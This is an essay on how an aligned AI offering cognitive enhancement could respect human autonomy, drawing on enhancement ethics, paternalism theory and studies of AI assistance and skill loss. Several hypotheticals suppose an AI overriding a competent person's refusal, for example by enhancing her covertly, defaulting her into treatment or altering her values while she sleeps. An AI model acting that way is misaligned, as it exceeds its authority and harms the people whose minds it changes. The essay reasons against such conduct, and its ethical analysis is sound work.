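# What respecting human autonomy would require of an aligned AI offering cognitive enhancement

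## The offer, and the two meanings of autonomy

Cognitive enhancement means improving a healthy person's mental capacities, such as memory, attention or reasoning, with a drug, a device, a genetic change or close coupling with software. Today's methods are weak. An AI much better than people at neuroscience might find strong ones, and if it also wanted people to do well, it would have an obvious reason to offer them. A person's autonomy is roughly her standing as the one who runs her own life. How would the AI have to make the offer, and respond to her answer, to respect that autonomy?

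Deciding whether to accept cognitive enhancement is harder than deciding about ordinary medicine, because enhancement alters the mind the person uses to judge it. Someone considering a knee operation can use the same mind to decide on it and, a year later, to judge whether it went well. With enhancement, she first judges with a mind that, if the AI is right, is worse at hard questions than the one she could have. Afterwards she judges with the better mind, but if the enhancement also changed what she cares about, her approval may be just another of its effects. She could leave the decision to the AI, but then she wouldn't be making it herself.

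Education is a bit like this too. A student of eighteen can't appraise a philosophy degree the way she will at twenty-two, and people accept that. But a degree changes her mostly through reasons she can argue with, and she can drop out partway through. An intervention on the brain can change someone without giving her reasons. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, cite experiments going back to the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield in the 1930s, in which stimulating the brain produced a desire to move. They suggest that a more precise version of the technique could implant specific intentions, changing what a person wishes to do as well as what she does.

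### What counts as enhancement, and what exists

Philosophers usually define enhancement more narrowly than the definition above does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines it as a biomedical intervention that improves a person's form or functioning beyond what health requires. On this view, no device or drug is an enhancement in itself. The same ankle-strengthening surgery is a treatment for an injured cyclist and an enhancement for a healthy one who wants an edge. Enhancements also improve particular traits rather than whole persons, so they come with trade-offs. For example, a longer life may bring a longer period of frailty.

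The line between treatment and enhancement is blurry. A vaccine, for example, raises resistance to disease above its normal level, and few people object. But the line still identifies the cases at issue here, in which nobody can say that the person *needs* the intervention.

The restriction to biomedical means is less useful. A program that thinks alongside a person all day could change how she reasons and what she wants without any biomedical intervention. Gordon and Seth draw on philosophical work on the "extended mind", the view that notebooks and phones can already be part of a person's cognition. They think an implant would offer an immediacy that a notebook lacks, but for questions of autonomy it probably doesn't matter much whether the hardware is inside or outside the skull.

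Drugs are the most familiar kind of enhancement, and they are disappointing. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested three prescription drugs that students and office workers take to think better: methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 took each drug once and a placebo once, in random order, at least a week apart. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which pill was which. After each pill, they worked on knapsack problems, in which they had to pick the most valuable combination of items that stayed under a weight limit. These problems are a decent stand-in for planning a budget or a delivery route, since random searching does badly and the obvious shortcut (taking the items with the most value per unit of weight) often fails.

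People worked harder on the drugs. They spent longer on each problem and moved more items in and out of the knapsack. These increases were clear on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine but less clear on modafinil. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones under placebo. But each move added less value on average on all three drugs, and the finished knapsacks were worth slightly less. The chance of finding the best solution, about one in two, did not change significantly. Participants who were above average under placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to a less systematic search, because people's first full knapsack had less in common with the best one.

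That result covers only one dose and one type of puzzle, and the drugs do seem to help with some things. *The impact of neuroscience on society*, a review of the evidence, reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate improve learning in healthy people, mainly when the test comes after a delay. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but no significant effect on attention or executive function (roughly, planning and self-control). So the drugs may help a student who is cramming. Another trial, *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, found no effect on cognition, possibly because the participants were already scoring near the maximum, but the drug did improve their sense of wellbeing.

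These results are a small real-life example of the puzzle about judging an enhancement from the inside. A person on one of these drugs works longer and may feel better, which is what she would expect to notice if the drug were making her smarter, so she would have trouble telling whether it is.

Implants do far more, but the people they help are patients. A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or does both. Gordon and Seth report that paralysed patients could communicate through a BCI at 15 words a minute in 2021 and 78 in 2023. They also report that implants that stimulate the brain ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. According to NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology, in March 2026 China became the first country to clear an implanted BCI for the market.

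Neurotechnology so far offers healthy people almost no cognitive enhancement. In November 2026, the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, released policy recommendations titled *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026), their central finding is that no brain-computer interface on sale has shown robust augmentation beyond normal human ability in real-world conditions. The experts they consulted expect the first real gains to come in controlling external devices. These experts think cognitive enhancement has to wait for a deeper understanding of neuroscience, and the report gives no dates. Companies sell headbands that promise better focus, but the Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our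 brain commons* (2026) warns of a significant gap between what neurotechnology firms advertise and what their products can do.

Gordon and Seth's figures suggest how far implants still have to go. A state-of-the-art implant has around 1,000 electrodes, each of which picks up a few neurons, so it reaches fewer than one in a million of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex. Safety is another obstacle. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up, and declined to treat any design as generally safe. Someone who cannot speak may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person has much less reason to.

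Genetic selection means choosing among embryos by their predicted traits. A few fertility companies already rank embryos by genetic scores that only weakly predict intelligence. Selection can't enhance anyone already alive, so it can't be part of an offer that an adult considers for herself.

That leaves software, the only kind already in mass use. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than a billion people using standalone AI systems each month. With a good assistant, a person can produce an analysis she could never have produced alone. It is less clear whether she thinks better, since the gain may disappear when she stops using the assistant.

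So a large, lasting improvement in a healthy adult's reasoning is hypothetical for now. But the poor record of pills and headbands is weak evidence about what a very capable AI could devise. The biggest obstacle Gordon and Seth identify is ignorance of how the brain works, which such an AI might remedy.

### What alignment leaves open

An aligned AI here means one that is trying to do what is good for people by standards they could accept. This is a strong assumption, which rules out an AI that pushes enhancement to make money for its owner or because enhanced people would be easier to steer. An aligned AI may still misjudge what would be good for a particular person, or how a treatment will affect her.

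Without such strong assumptions, the question would be too easy. We don't need a theory of autonomy to object to an AI that alters people's minds to exploit them, but the case is difficult when the AI means well and is probably correct.

Some writers on alignment aim for a weaker target, an AI that does what its user intends. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that such systems can reduce people's control over their own lives even if they tell the truth and coerce nobody. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes one way this could happen. An assistant that serves every want a user expresses will reinforce her passing impulses, including those she would later reject. Over time, she may drift from the many things she cared about towards a few thin goals that are easy to optimise.

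One natural repair is to have the AI aim at the person's good and not just at what she asks for. Laukkonen and colleagues defend a version of this, which they call positive alignment, in which AI actively supports human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. They recognise that this could go wrong, and distinguish "consented guidance", where a user authorises a system to help her live up to her own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else defines or enforces those goals. An AI that really does aim at people's flourishing could do either.

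Suppose a surgeon removing a patient's appendix realises that she could also improve his memory, at no risk, while he is under anaesthetic, and she does so. He is better off by any measure, but he is still entitled to be furious. Although the surgeon meant to help him and succeeded, she wronged him by making a decision that was his to make. His complaint would be just as strong if a well-meaning AI had done the same.

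On a demanding reading of the definition, an aligned AI would never operate on people's brains without asking, because "standards people could accept" would forbid it. But somebody still has to work out what those standards require when an AI offers to alter a person's mind, and the AI has to get that right too. It could have kind intentions and an excellent grasp of human welfare and still get this wrong.

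### Capacity and right

"Autonomy" has two meanings, and the difference between them matters a great deal for cognitive enhancement. Autonomy as a capacity is the ability to form, examine and act on one's own aims. It comes in degrees, and illness, alcohol, schooling or sleep can raise or lower it. Autonomy as a right is the authority to decide about one's own life, which every competent adult holds equally, whatever their ability.

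Gordon and Seth quote the mission statement of Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, which includes the aim to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs". Here "autonomy" means the capacity to act on one's aims. A paralysed woman may have lost much of that capacity, but she still has the authority to decide what happens to her.

The case of Tomas, who has inherited some money, shows how the two meanings differ. He is legally competent, but he reads slowly, rarely compares his options and tends to do whatever the last person he spoke to suggested. He is about to invest the whole sum in his cousin's restaurant. His autonomy as a capacity is fairly low, but he has full autonomy as a right, so his sister, a shrewd investor who knows him well, has no more say over his money than a stranger has.

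Suppose the sister has a drug that would make Tomas a careful and independent thinker, and she slips it into his coffee. She has increased his autonomy as a capacity but violated it as a right. If she leaves the coffee alone, she respects his right, but his capacity stays the same. She could truthfully say that the drug "increases his autonomy", but that would not answer his objection.

Most people think autonomy as a right depends somehow on autonomy as a capacity, since babies have neither. The usual view is that a person needs enough ability to count as competent, but that ability above this threshold brings no more authority. It is fair to ask why the threshold should sit where it does, and the question will become more pressing if enhancement greatly raises the upper limit of human ability. But without some such threshold, the sister's superior judgement would already give her a claim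 on Tomas's money, and very few people would accept that.

### Ana's case

Ana is 45, healthy and reasonably content. An aligned AI offers her a staged course of enhancement that would greatly improve her reasoning and memory. We assume the course is medically safe. This assumption is generous given what Tu found about implants, but without it the bodily risks alone could decide the question.

The AI also tells her that the course will probably change some of what she values. It expects some of her tastes to shift, and the detective novels she reads most evenings may come to bore her. It expects her to see less of certain friends and more of people she hasn't met yet. She may also become less committed to some things, perhaps the choir she has sung in for twenty years. The AI can estimate how likely each change is but can't be sure which will happen. It thinks she would be better off on the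 whole, and that she would later agree.

Ana is healthy, so no illness forces her to decide, and she can take as long as she likes. She is also competent. Children, and adults who have lost the ability to decide for themselves, raise different problems because someone else already has to choose for them. From here on, "a person" means a competent adult, except where a case involves a child or a patient who cannot decide.

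The AI might well tell Ana that the course would make her more autonomous. If autonomy means the right to run her own life, this is false, because she already has that right as fully as anyone can, and she can turn the offer down for a bad reason or for none. The claim may be true if autonomy means the capacity to run her own life, depending on whether reasoning and remembering better would make her better at it.

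## Whether a more capable mind is a more autonomous one

Would better reasoning and memory make Ana better at running her own life? Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Autonomy and Enhancement*, argue that cognitive enhancement generally has this effect. Their argument is short:

1. On almost any account of autonomy, people become more autonomous as they get better at reasoning and understanding.
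2. Cognitive enhancement makes people better at reasoning and understanding.
3. So cognitive enhancement generally makes people more autonomous.

Philosophers disagree about what autonomy is, so an argument that relied on one definition would persuade only people who accept that definition. Schaefer and colleagues therefore look for something the rival definitions share, and they settle on reasoning, by which they mean drawing valid conclusions, understanding the facts and critically examining arguments, including one's own. They don't claim that autonomy is only reasoning. They compare autonomy to well-being, where philosophers with opposed theories can still agree that close relationships are good for people.

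Schaefer and colleagues start from cases in which people plainly lose autonomy, such as brainwashing, manipulation and deception. All of these interfere with a person's reasoning, so someone who reasons better should be harder to control. Some evidence supports this. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people will give obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines if everyone around them does. Schaefer and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which more intelligent people went along with the group less. But those studies compared different people, so they don't show that raising someone's intelligence would make them conform less. Schaefer and colleagues also know of no similar studies on deception.

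The premise that enhancement improves reasoning depends on which abilities improve, though it may look true by definition. Schaefer and colleagues accept that doing complex sums or recalling obscure words would add little to anyone's autonomy. The stimulants that Bowman and colleagues tested made people less systematic, so they probably don't satisfy the premise at all. Ana's course does, because we have assumed that it greatly improves her reasoning.

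### Testing the argument on different accounts of autonomy

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires, and that they govern themselves when the two agree. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't is at odds with herself when she lights up. Better reasoning could help her notice the conflict and plan how to quit, though it might not reduce the craving.

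This account also makes it hard to object to a change that alters both what a person wants and whether she approves of wanting it. Ana loves her choir and is glad that she does. If the course left her indifferent to singing, and content to be indifferent, she would approve of her own attitude both before and after. The philosopher John Christman adds a condition that would help: a person must also accept the process that gave her the desires.

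The case that enhancement increases autonomy is strongest on accounts that connect autonomy to reasons, where a person governs herself to the extent that she can recognise good reasons and act on them. Schaefer and colleagues give the example of someone who likes sunny weather and chooses to live in England because she thinks the climate is pleasant. A sharper person would make fewer mistakes like that. The exception is someone who starts with badly false beliefs and uses her new abilities to build a more elaborate system on top of them. Schaefer and colleagues reply that this would count against education too. That seems right on average, though enhancement could still leave some people worse off.

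Their survey leaves out relational accounts, which hold that a person's autonomy depends partly on her relationships and social position. Some relational theorists stress that people need others to listen to them and argue with them to keep judging for themselves. Ana's course could support or weaken her autonomy in this respect, since the AI expects her to drift from some friends and make new ones.

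Marina Oshana, in *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), holds that nobody is autonomous while somebody else controls their life. On her view, a wife whose husband keeps all the money and decides where she may go isn't autonomous, however well she reasons. A sharper mind might help her plan an escape, but she would have to escape to become autonomous.

The same problem comes up outside relational theories. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule that involves authenticity (having values that are really one's own) and agency (having the opportunity and freedom to act on them), with competence supporting both. Cognitive enhancement directly affects only competence. A genius in prison has plenty of competence but very little agency, so making her cleverer would add little to her autonomy. Schaefer and colleagues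 can accept this, because they claim only that enhancement *generally* raises autonomy. Ana is free to act on her plans, so she is the sort of person enhancement should help.

### Overthinking and the reversal test

Someone who reasons so much that they see every consideration may never manage to make even a small choice, such as which fridge to buy. Schaefer and colleagues concede that some abilities may have an ideal level, beyond which more of them makes a person less autonomous. But they think most people are below that level, and they point out that reasoning well includes knowing when to stop.

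To support the claim that most people are below the ideal, they use the *reversal test*, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published in 2006. It checks for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer how things are just because they are that way. Someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, is claiming that the present level happens to be about the best one. That would be quite a coincidence, so she owes an explanation. Hardly anyone thinks people would run their lives better if they reasoned slightly worse, so anyone who thinks they also wouldn't benefit from reasoning slightly better needs to explain why.

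Bostrom and Ord accept that there are sometimes good reasons to keep a trait as it is. Evolution may have tuned it, changing it may be risky, and the disruption of switching may outweigh the benefit. To set that disruption aside, they imagine that a chemical in the water supply will dull everyone's mind, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly cancels the effect. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than they were to begin with. Most people would oppose adding more of the chemical to keep everyone as they are, which suggests that they don't really think the old level was best.

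This argument is strong when applied to a population's average intelligence, but weaker when applied to what Ana should want for herself. She has built her life around the mind she has, so it's no coincidence that the two fit. She might lose her choir and some of her friends if she became much cleverer, and other things she loves if she became much duller. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people can reasonably want to keep a particular thing they value even when they could swap it for something better, and most parents feel that way about their children. If Ana feels that way about her life, she isn't making a mistake that the reversal test could expose.

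The test also doesn't work on objections that aren't about levels. Tomas would object if his sister put a drug in his coffee, whether it was meant to sharpen his mind or dull it. He opposes a change in both directions, but he can easily explain that he objects because she didn't ask him.

### Sandel on giftedness

Michael Sandel's objection to enhancement, in *The Case against Perfection* (2007), also concerns the attitude behind it rather than the level of ability it produces. He thinks the wish to enhance expresses a drive to master human nature, and that people who give in to it stop appreciating their talents as gifts, things they didn't wholly earn and don't wholly control. He worries most about parents who design their children, but has similar worries about adults who enhance themselves. If people came to see their abilities as their own achievements, he argues, they would have less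 humility and less sympathy for those with fewer gifts.

Schaefer and colleagues suggest in reply that we could use enhancement to make people more humble. That may not answer Sandel, who could say that a person who takes a pill for humility is still trying to master herself. A better reply is that people can want a better mind for reasons other than mastery. Ana might accept because she is curious or wants to understand her daughter's physics homework. People who study hard for years are also trying to improve what they were given, yet few of us think they lack humility.

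Even if Sandel is right, he hasn't shown that enhancement makes people less autonomous. He doubts that autonomy explains what is wrong with it, partly because nobody chooses her own genes anyway. But his objection still matters to Ana's case, because if she shares it, she has a serious reason to refuse that an AI couldn't dismiss as ignorance or fear.

### Depending on the supplier

Suppose Ana's new abilities depend on software that the AI runs, or on an implant that only the AI can maintain. She may reason brilliantly, but the AI could take those abilities away, just as a kind landlord could still evict a tenant. On Oshana's view, that power alone could make her less autonomous than she was before the enhancement, even if the AI never uses it.

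Everyone depends on suppliers. People who wear glasses need opticians, and few people would call them less autonomous for it. But they can change opticians, and an optician doesn't influence how they think.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, give three reasons to think that depending on AI differs from depending on writing or calculators. AI can take over judgement, while a calculator takes over only arithmetic. Companies often design AI products to keep people using them. And an AI that adapts to its user learns more about her while she gets less practice at whatever it does for her. They predict that people may eventually prefer being dependent, which would make the problem hard for them to notice. They present no new data for this theory.

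Their point about commercial design doesn't apply to an aligned AI, which has no interest in keeping Ana dependent on it, but the other two points do. So if the AI could give her about the same benefit in a form that keeps working without it, or that other suppliers could maintain, her autonomy would be a reason to offer that form.

### Doing the thinking and having it done

Software that thinks for Ana may not improve her mind at all. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller describe the usual distinction between an enhancement and a tool. A calculator gives its user the right answer to a long multiplication by doing the mathematics for her, so she doesn't get any better at it. They use "intellectual augmentation" as a broader term for anything that improves a person's decisions or mental performance, whether or not it changes how her own mind works.

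When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a man sat at the board and placed the stones for it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, Nyholm (2023) imagines that this man barely knew the game and received AlphaGo's moves through a hidden earpiece. Sedol would have thought he was facing a player better than himself, though without the earpiece the man would be as bad at Go as ever.

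Someone who believes in the extended mind could say that AlphaGo had become part of the man's mind, so he had improved. Nyholm reports that even sympathetic philosophers, including David Chalmers, who co-invented the idea, doubt that it covers systems that work as independently as AlphaGo. Nyholm also suggests testing whether the person has done anything that deserves praise, which the man at the board hasn't. This test is less useful for autonomy, though. If Ana woke up tomorrow with a far better memory, she would deserve no praise for having it, but it would still be hers to use in running her life.

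Her autonomy seems to depend more on whether she can follow the reasoning and reject it. Counting the AI as part of her extended mind shouldn't reassure us about this, because on the standard conditions a device qualifies only if she accepts its output more or less automatically. People already accept AI output too readily. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

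Ana still doesn't have to do everything herself. Erler and Müller imagine Theodore, who has no interest in learning to invest and leaves his savings to an adviser. They see nothing wrong with that, and it's hard to disagree. They worry more about a person who always defers to an AI on serious moral choices and can only repeat its reasons. One alternative they discuss is a "Socratic" adviser that would prod the person to work out their own view.

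### Whether AI assistance builds or weakens skills

Software that does the work for people could also make them worse at it through lack of practice. In most experiments on this, researchers give some people an AI assistant and others none, then take the assistant away and test everyone. At first sight, the results conflict.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam when no one had AI. Another group, who used the same model instructed to give hints instead of solutions, did 127% better on the practice problems and not detectably worse on the exam.

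Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three online trials. In one, people did fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar until the researchers removed it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems on average, compared with 74% for people who had never had the AI. The comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded anyone who failed too many of the earlier problems, and weak students with the AI could pass by asking it for the answers.

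A second trial fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). That is 0.20 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small (0.8 is large). A third trial, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. Participants took the tests within minutes of losing the AI and earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some of the gap may be a temporary loss of motivation.

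A study of programmers found a larger effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without. Those with AI understood the library less well afterwards and weren't significantly faster on average. Fan gives the gap on the later quiz as 17%, or 0.74 standard deviations, which is close to a large effect, but the study had only 52 developers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that those who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored under 40%.

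Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, and randomly chose which students could use AI. Those who could use it scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards. A week later they still led by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) and wrote better essays without help.

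The most likely explanation for the conflict is that people used the AI differently. Among the AI users in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 61% worked with it, mainly to have things explained, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, 61% of the AI group said they mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, and keener students may be more likely to ask for hints. Bastani and colleagues' trial is better evidence because they assigned students to the version that gave hints.

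*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with logic puzzles. Its 124 participants could use points to get a clue that was always right, and were randomly assigned to clues that took few points, clues that took many, or no clues. People whose clues took few points were slower once the clues were gone, but just as accurate. People who spent longer thinking for themselves improved more, and the number of clues they asked for made no clear difference beyond that. People's scores with AI also overstated how well they did without it. Ana would probably overrate her progress if she judged it by what she achieved with an assistant running.

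A coaching AI doesn't help people who ignore it. Oreopoulos and Low (2026, *One Click Away*) ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of an AI tutor that coached students in mathematics instead of giving answers. They found gains of about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, roughly what students get from the same exercises without AI. Students consulted the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

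Evidence on lasting loss is limited. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot. The chatbot users scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But that result concerns material they never learned properly, and Ana at 45 has more to fear from losing skills she already has.

The best-known study of this, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), looked at experienced doctors who had got used to AI help with colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Bengio and colleagues give this as a drop of about 6%, but it is six percentage points, or about a fifth. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a survey of the evidence, gives several reasons to doubt the result: the study had only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed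 in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per examination didn't fall significantly. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better work on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, though junior ones didn't.

AI assistance can leave people less able to do a task alone, at least in the short run, but it can also teach them. Which happens seems to depend mostly on whether they keep doing the thinking. An AI that offered Ana software as an enhancement should therefore test her unaided ability before and after she uses it. It should also ask which skills she wants to keep, since she may be happy to forget how to do her taxes.

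### From promoting autonomy to imposing it

Suppose the AI gets all of this right, and Ana's course really would raise her capacity to run her own life. Then the AI has a good reason to offer it. But the conclusion that anyone may enhance her without her agreement requires the further premise that whoever can raise a person's capacity for autonomy may do so without her permission. Nothing in Schaefer and colleagues' argument supports that premise, and the case of Tomas's sister shows what is wrong with it.

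Schaefer and colleagues themselves say that if a person is less autonomous, that doesn't justify making more of her decisions for her. In their view, the usual remedy is to help her decide better. Someone might still defend imposing an enhancement on her once because it would make her more autonomous later, but that would require a separate argument for paternalism.

They do defend enhancement without consent in one case, that of embryos. Jürgen Habermas objects to people being designed by others. They reply that an embryo isn't yet an autonomous agent whose decision anyone could override, and that parents have to choose without the child's input in any case. They add that even if prenatal enhancement did violate a right, the violation might be slight and the benefit far greater. Ana, unlike an embryo, already has the authority to decide what happens to her brain, and the AI can ask her.

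## Paternalism by an adviser that knows better

Suppose the AI does ask Ana, and she says no. It still thinks the course would do her good, and on questions like this it is right more often than she is. Overriding her would be *paternalism*, interfering with a person for her own good without her consent. Most people put up with a little paternalism, such as seat-belt laws, but dislike extensive paternalism, partly because the officials and relatives who interfere are usually about as fallible as the person they interfere with. That objection is much weaker against an AI that really does know better.

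### Soft and hard paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a competent adult to protect other people, but not merely for the adult's own good. He allowed intervention when people don't know what they are doing. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may grab him, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it.

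The philosopher Joel Feinberg used cases like this to distinguish *soft* paternalism, which interferes with a choice that isn't informed or voluntary, from *hard* paternalism, which interferes even with one that is. According to *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh, 2015), Feinberg thought the soft kind was not really paternalism, since it only lets the person do what they want. The passer-by needs to hold the man only until he knows about the bridge. If the man still wants to cross, only a hard paternalist would keep holding him.

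Soft paternalism would allow Ana's AI to do very little. If she declines because she thinks the course involves open brain surgery, when it actually involves a daily tablet, the AI can tell her so. If her brother has threatened her, the AI can treat her refusal as not yet an answer. But even when her refusal rests on a mistake, the AI has no reason to act first and explain afterwards, because Ana will probably be just as healthy next year, whereas the man on the bridge will fall in seconds. The distinction matters more if she accepts by mistake, for example because she believes her love of the choir is safe. A soft paternalist would then have the AI wait until she understands that it isn't.

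Den Hartogh points out that the bridge case is unusually easy, because the man will be grateful once he hears the explanation. A woman with dementia may never accept her family's reasons for not letting her cook, so they may be unable to justify the decision to her even if it is justified. An AI could be in the same position with Ana if its full case for the course were too complicated for her to follow. It might then conclude that her refusal was uninformed and that overriding it would be only soft paternalism.

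If knowing less than the AI made a refusal uninformed, the distinction between soft and hard paternalism would not protect any unenhanced person who refused. Patients know less than their surgeons, and we still count their refusals as informed if they understand the main facts that bear on the decision. The AI should apply the same standard to Ana.

### What remains of Mill's argument

In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. The utilitarian argument is that people usually know their own interests best, so interference usually does more harm than good. The other is that free choice matters in itself. Dworkin observes that the utilitarian argument can support only a presumption against interference, because the interferer will sometimes be right.

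A capable AI weakens even the presumption. Mill thought that the most ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. But an AI that had talked to Ana every day for ten years, and had studied a million people like her, might predict better than she could how she would feel about moving to Lisbon. If so, the case for leaving the decision to her rests mostly on Mill's other argument, that it matters whether she is the one who decides.

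Dworkin thinks this argument permits some paternalism too. Mill himself denied that people may sell themselves into slavery, since they would be giving up all their later choices. Dworkin takes this to suggest that we may sometimes interfere with a person to preserve her wider freedom. Someone could use this to justify enhancing Ana by force, because the course would probably leave her better at making choices. But that would mean the AI taking charge of her life, whereas a court that refuses to enforce a slave contract leaves the would-be slave in charge of his own. Dworkin also thinks that authorities should use any alternative that doesn't restrict liberty, even an expensive one. Here the AI has an easy alternative, because it can leave the offer open.

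Cholbi (2016) notes that Mill gives two competing answers to what paternalism interferes with, one of which is a person's liberty of action. That can't be the full answer for enhancement. If the AI changed Ana's ambitions while she slept, she would wake up free to act on every wish she then had. Mill also calls each person sovereign over "his own body and mind", which describes much better what the AI would have violated.

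A few philosophers defend hard paternalism. In *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, Pope argues that it is acceptable when seven conditions hold. The paper opens with Jonathan Glover's remark that the risks of a choice can be so disproportionate to its benefits that stronger pressure is in order once persuasion has failed. That is reasonable for a man who wants to run back into a burning house for his hat, but Ana's refusal doesn't put her in that kind of danger. She passes up an improvement and keeps the decent life she already has.

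A strict consequentialist could reply that missing a large benefit is as bad as suffering a large harm, and that Ana may be missing a very large benefit. By that reasoning, we should also force gifted teenagers to go to university. Almost nobody thinks we should, including most people who are sure the teenagers would be glad of it later.

### Arguing, nudging and setting a default

The AI could also try to change Ana's mind. If it tells her why it thinks she is wrong, as a friend would, it is giving her reasons, and she can tell it to drop the subject. (An AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would create a further problem for informed consent.)

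Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, discusses an adviser, proposed by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, that relies on the user's own values. It starts by asking her how much she cares about various things. She might give not harming others a weight of 1, obeying the law 0.5 and protecting the environment 0. The adviser then works out which of her options best fits those weights. Savulescu and Maslen see this as a way for the AI to be useful without being paternalistic.

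Klincewicz objects that such an adviser can't help someone whose values are the problem. He imagines John, who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it because he is prejudiced against Chinese people. John gives fairness and benevolence the highest weights, so the adviser tells him that his own values favour reporting the officer. He still does nothing, because he thinks those values don't always apply to Chinese people. Klincewicz prefers an adviser that uses moral theories such as utilitarianism and Kantianism to argue with people.

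Ana's case is awkward for an adviser based on weights, even though she isn't prejudiced. She can give the choir 0.9 and her detective novels 0.3, and the AI can tell her how the course scores on those weights, but the course may change them. An adviser that argues could at least discuss this with her. Klincewicz also hopes that people's excessive trust in machines would lead them to accept arguments from his adviser that they would reject from a person. If an AI is meant to respect Ana's judgement, that trust is a reason for it to hold back.

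The AI could also use a *nudge*, which changes what people tend to choose without taking away any of their options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the idea famous in *Nudge* (2008). Their standard example is a pension scheme that enrols new employees unless they opt out, which leads more people to save. Thaler and Sunstein call this "libertarian paternalism" because it steers people towards what is good for them but lets them refuse.

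Pension defaults work partly because some people never look at the form. That is tolerable when the result is a retirement fund. The equivalent for Ana would be a letter telling her that her course starts on Monday unless she cancels it. An AI that used this default would alter the minds of people who never decided anything, so the default should be no enhancement.

Sunstein would say that this is a nudge too, because every choice has to be presented in some form, so nobody can avoid nudging. An employer, for example, has to enrol people unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make them choose before they can continue. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) replies that this stretches the word "nudge". Old towns grew up without a planner, and it would be odd to say that they show planning to be inevitable. He also thinks that framing affects choices less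 often than popular books suggest, and cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after adjusting for journals' preference for positive results.

The two defaults in Ana's case differ in what the AI does to her, not just in how it words the question. Under one, it leaves her brain alone until she authorises a change, and under the other, it changes her brain without her authorisation. So we don't need to settle whether all choices involve nudges, even though the first default may well make her less likely to end up enhanced.

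The wording still matters. *Human Enhancement Ethics* (Bostrom and Savulescu, 2008) describes a study in which people were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they are, such as being at ease socially, than traits like concentration. That difference disappeared when the advertising slogan was "Become Who You Are" instead of "Become More Than Who You Are". The participants were only answering questions about hypothetical drugs, but it is worrying that such a small change affected what sounds like a deep conviction.

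The AI has to describe the course somehow, so it could describe it to Ana both ways, some days apart, and see whether her answer changes. If it does, the AI should tell her, and it shouldn't choose the description that gets her to agree.

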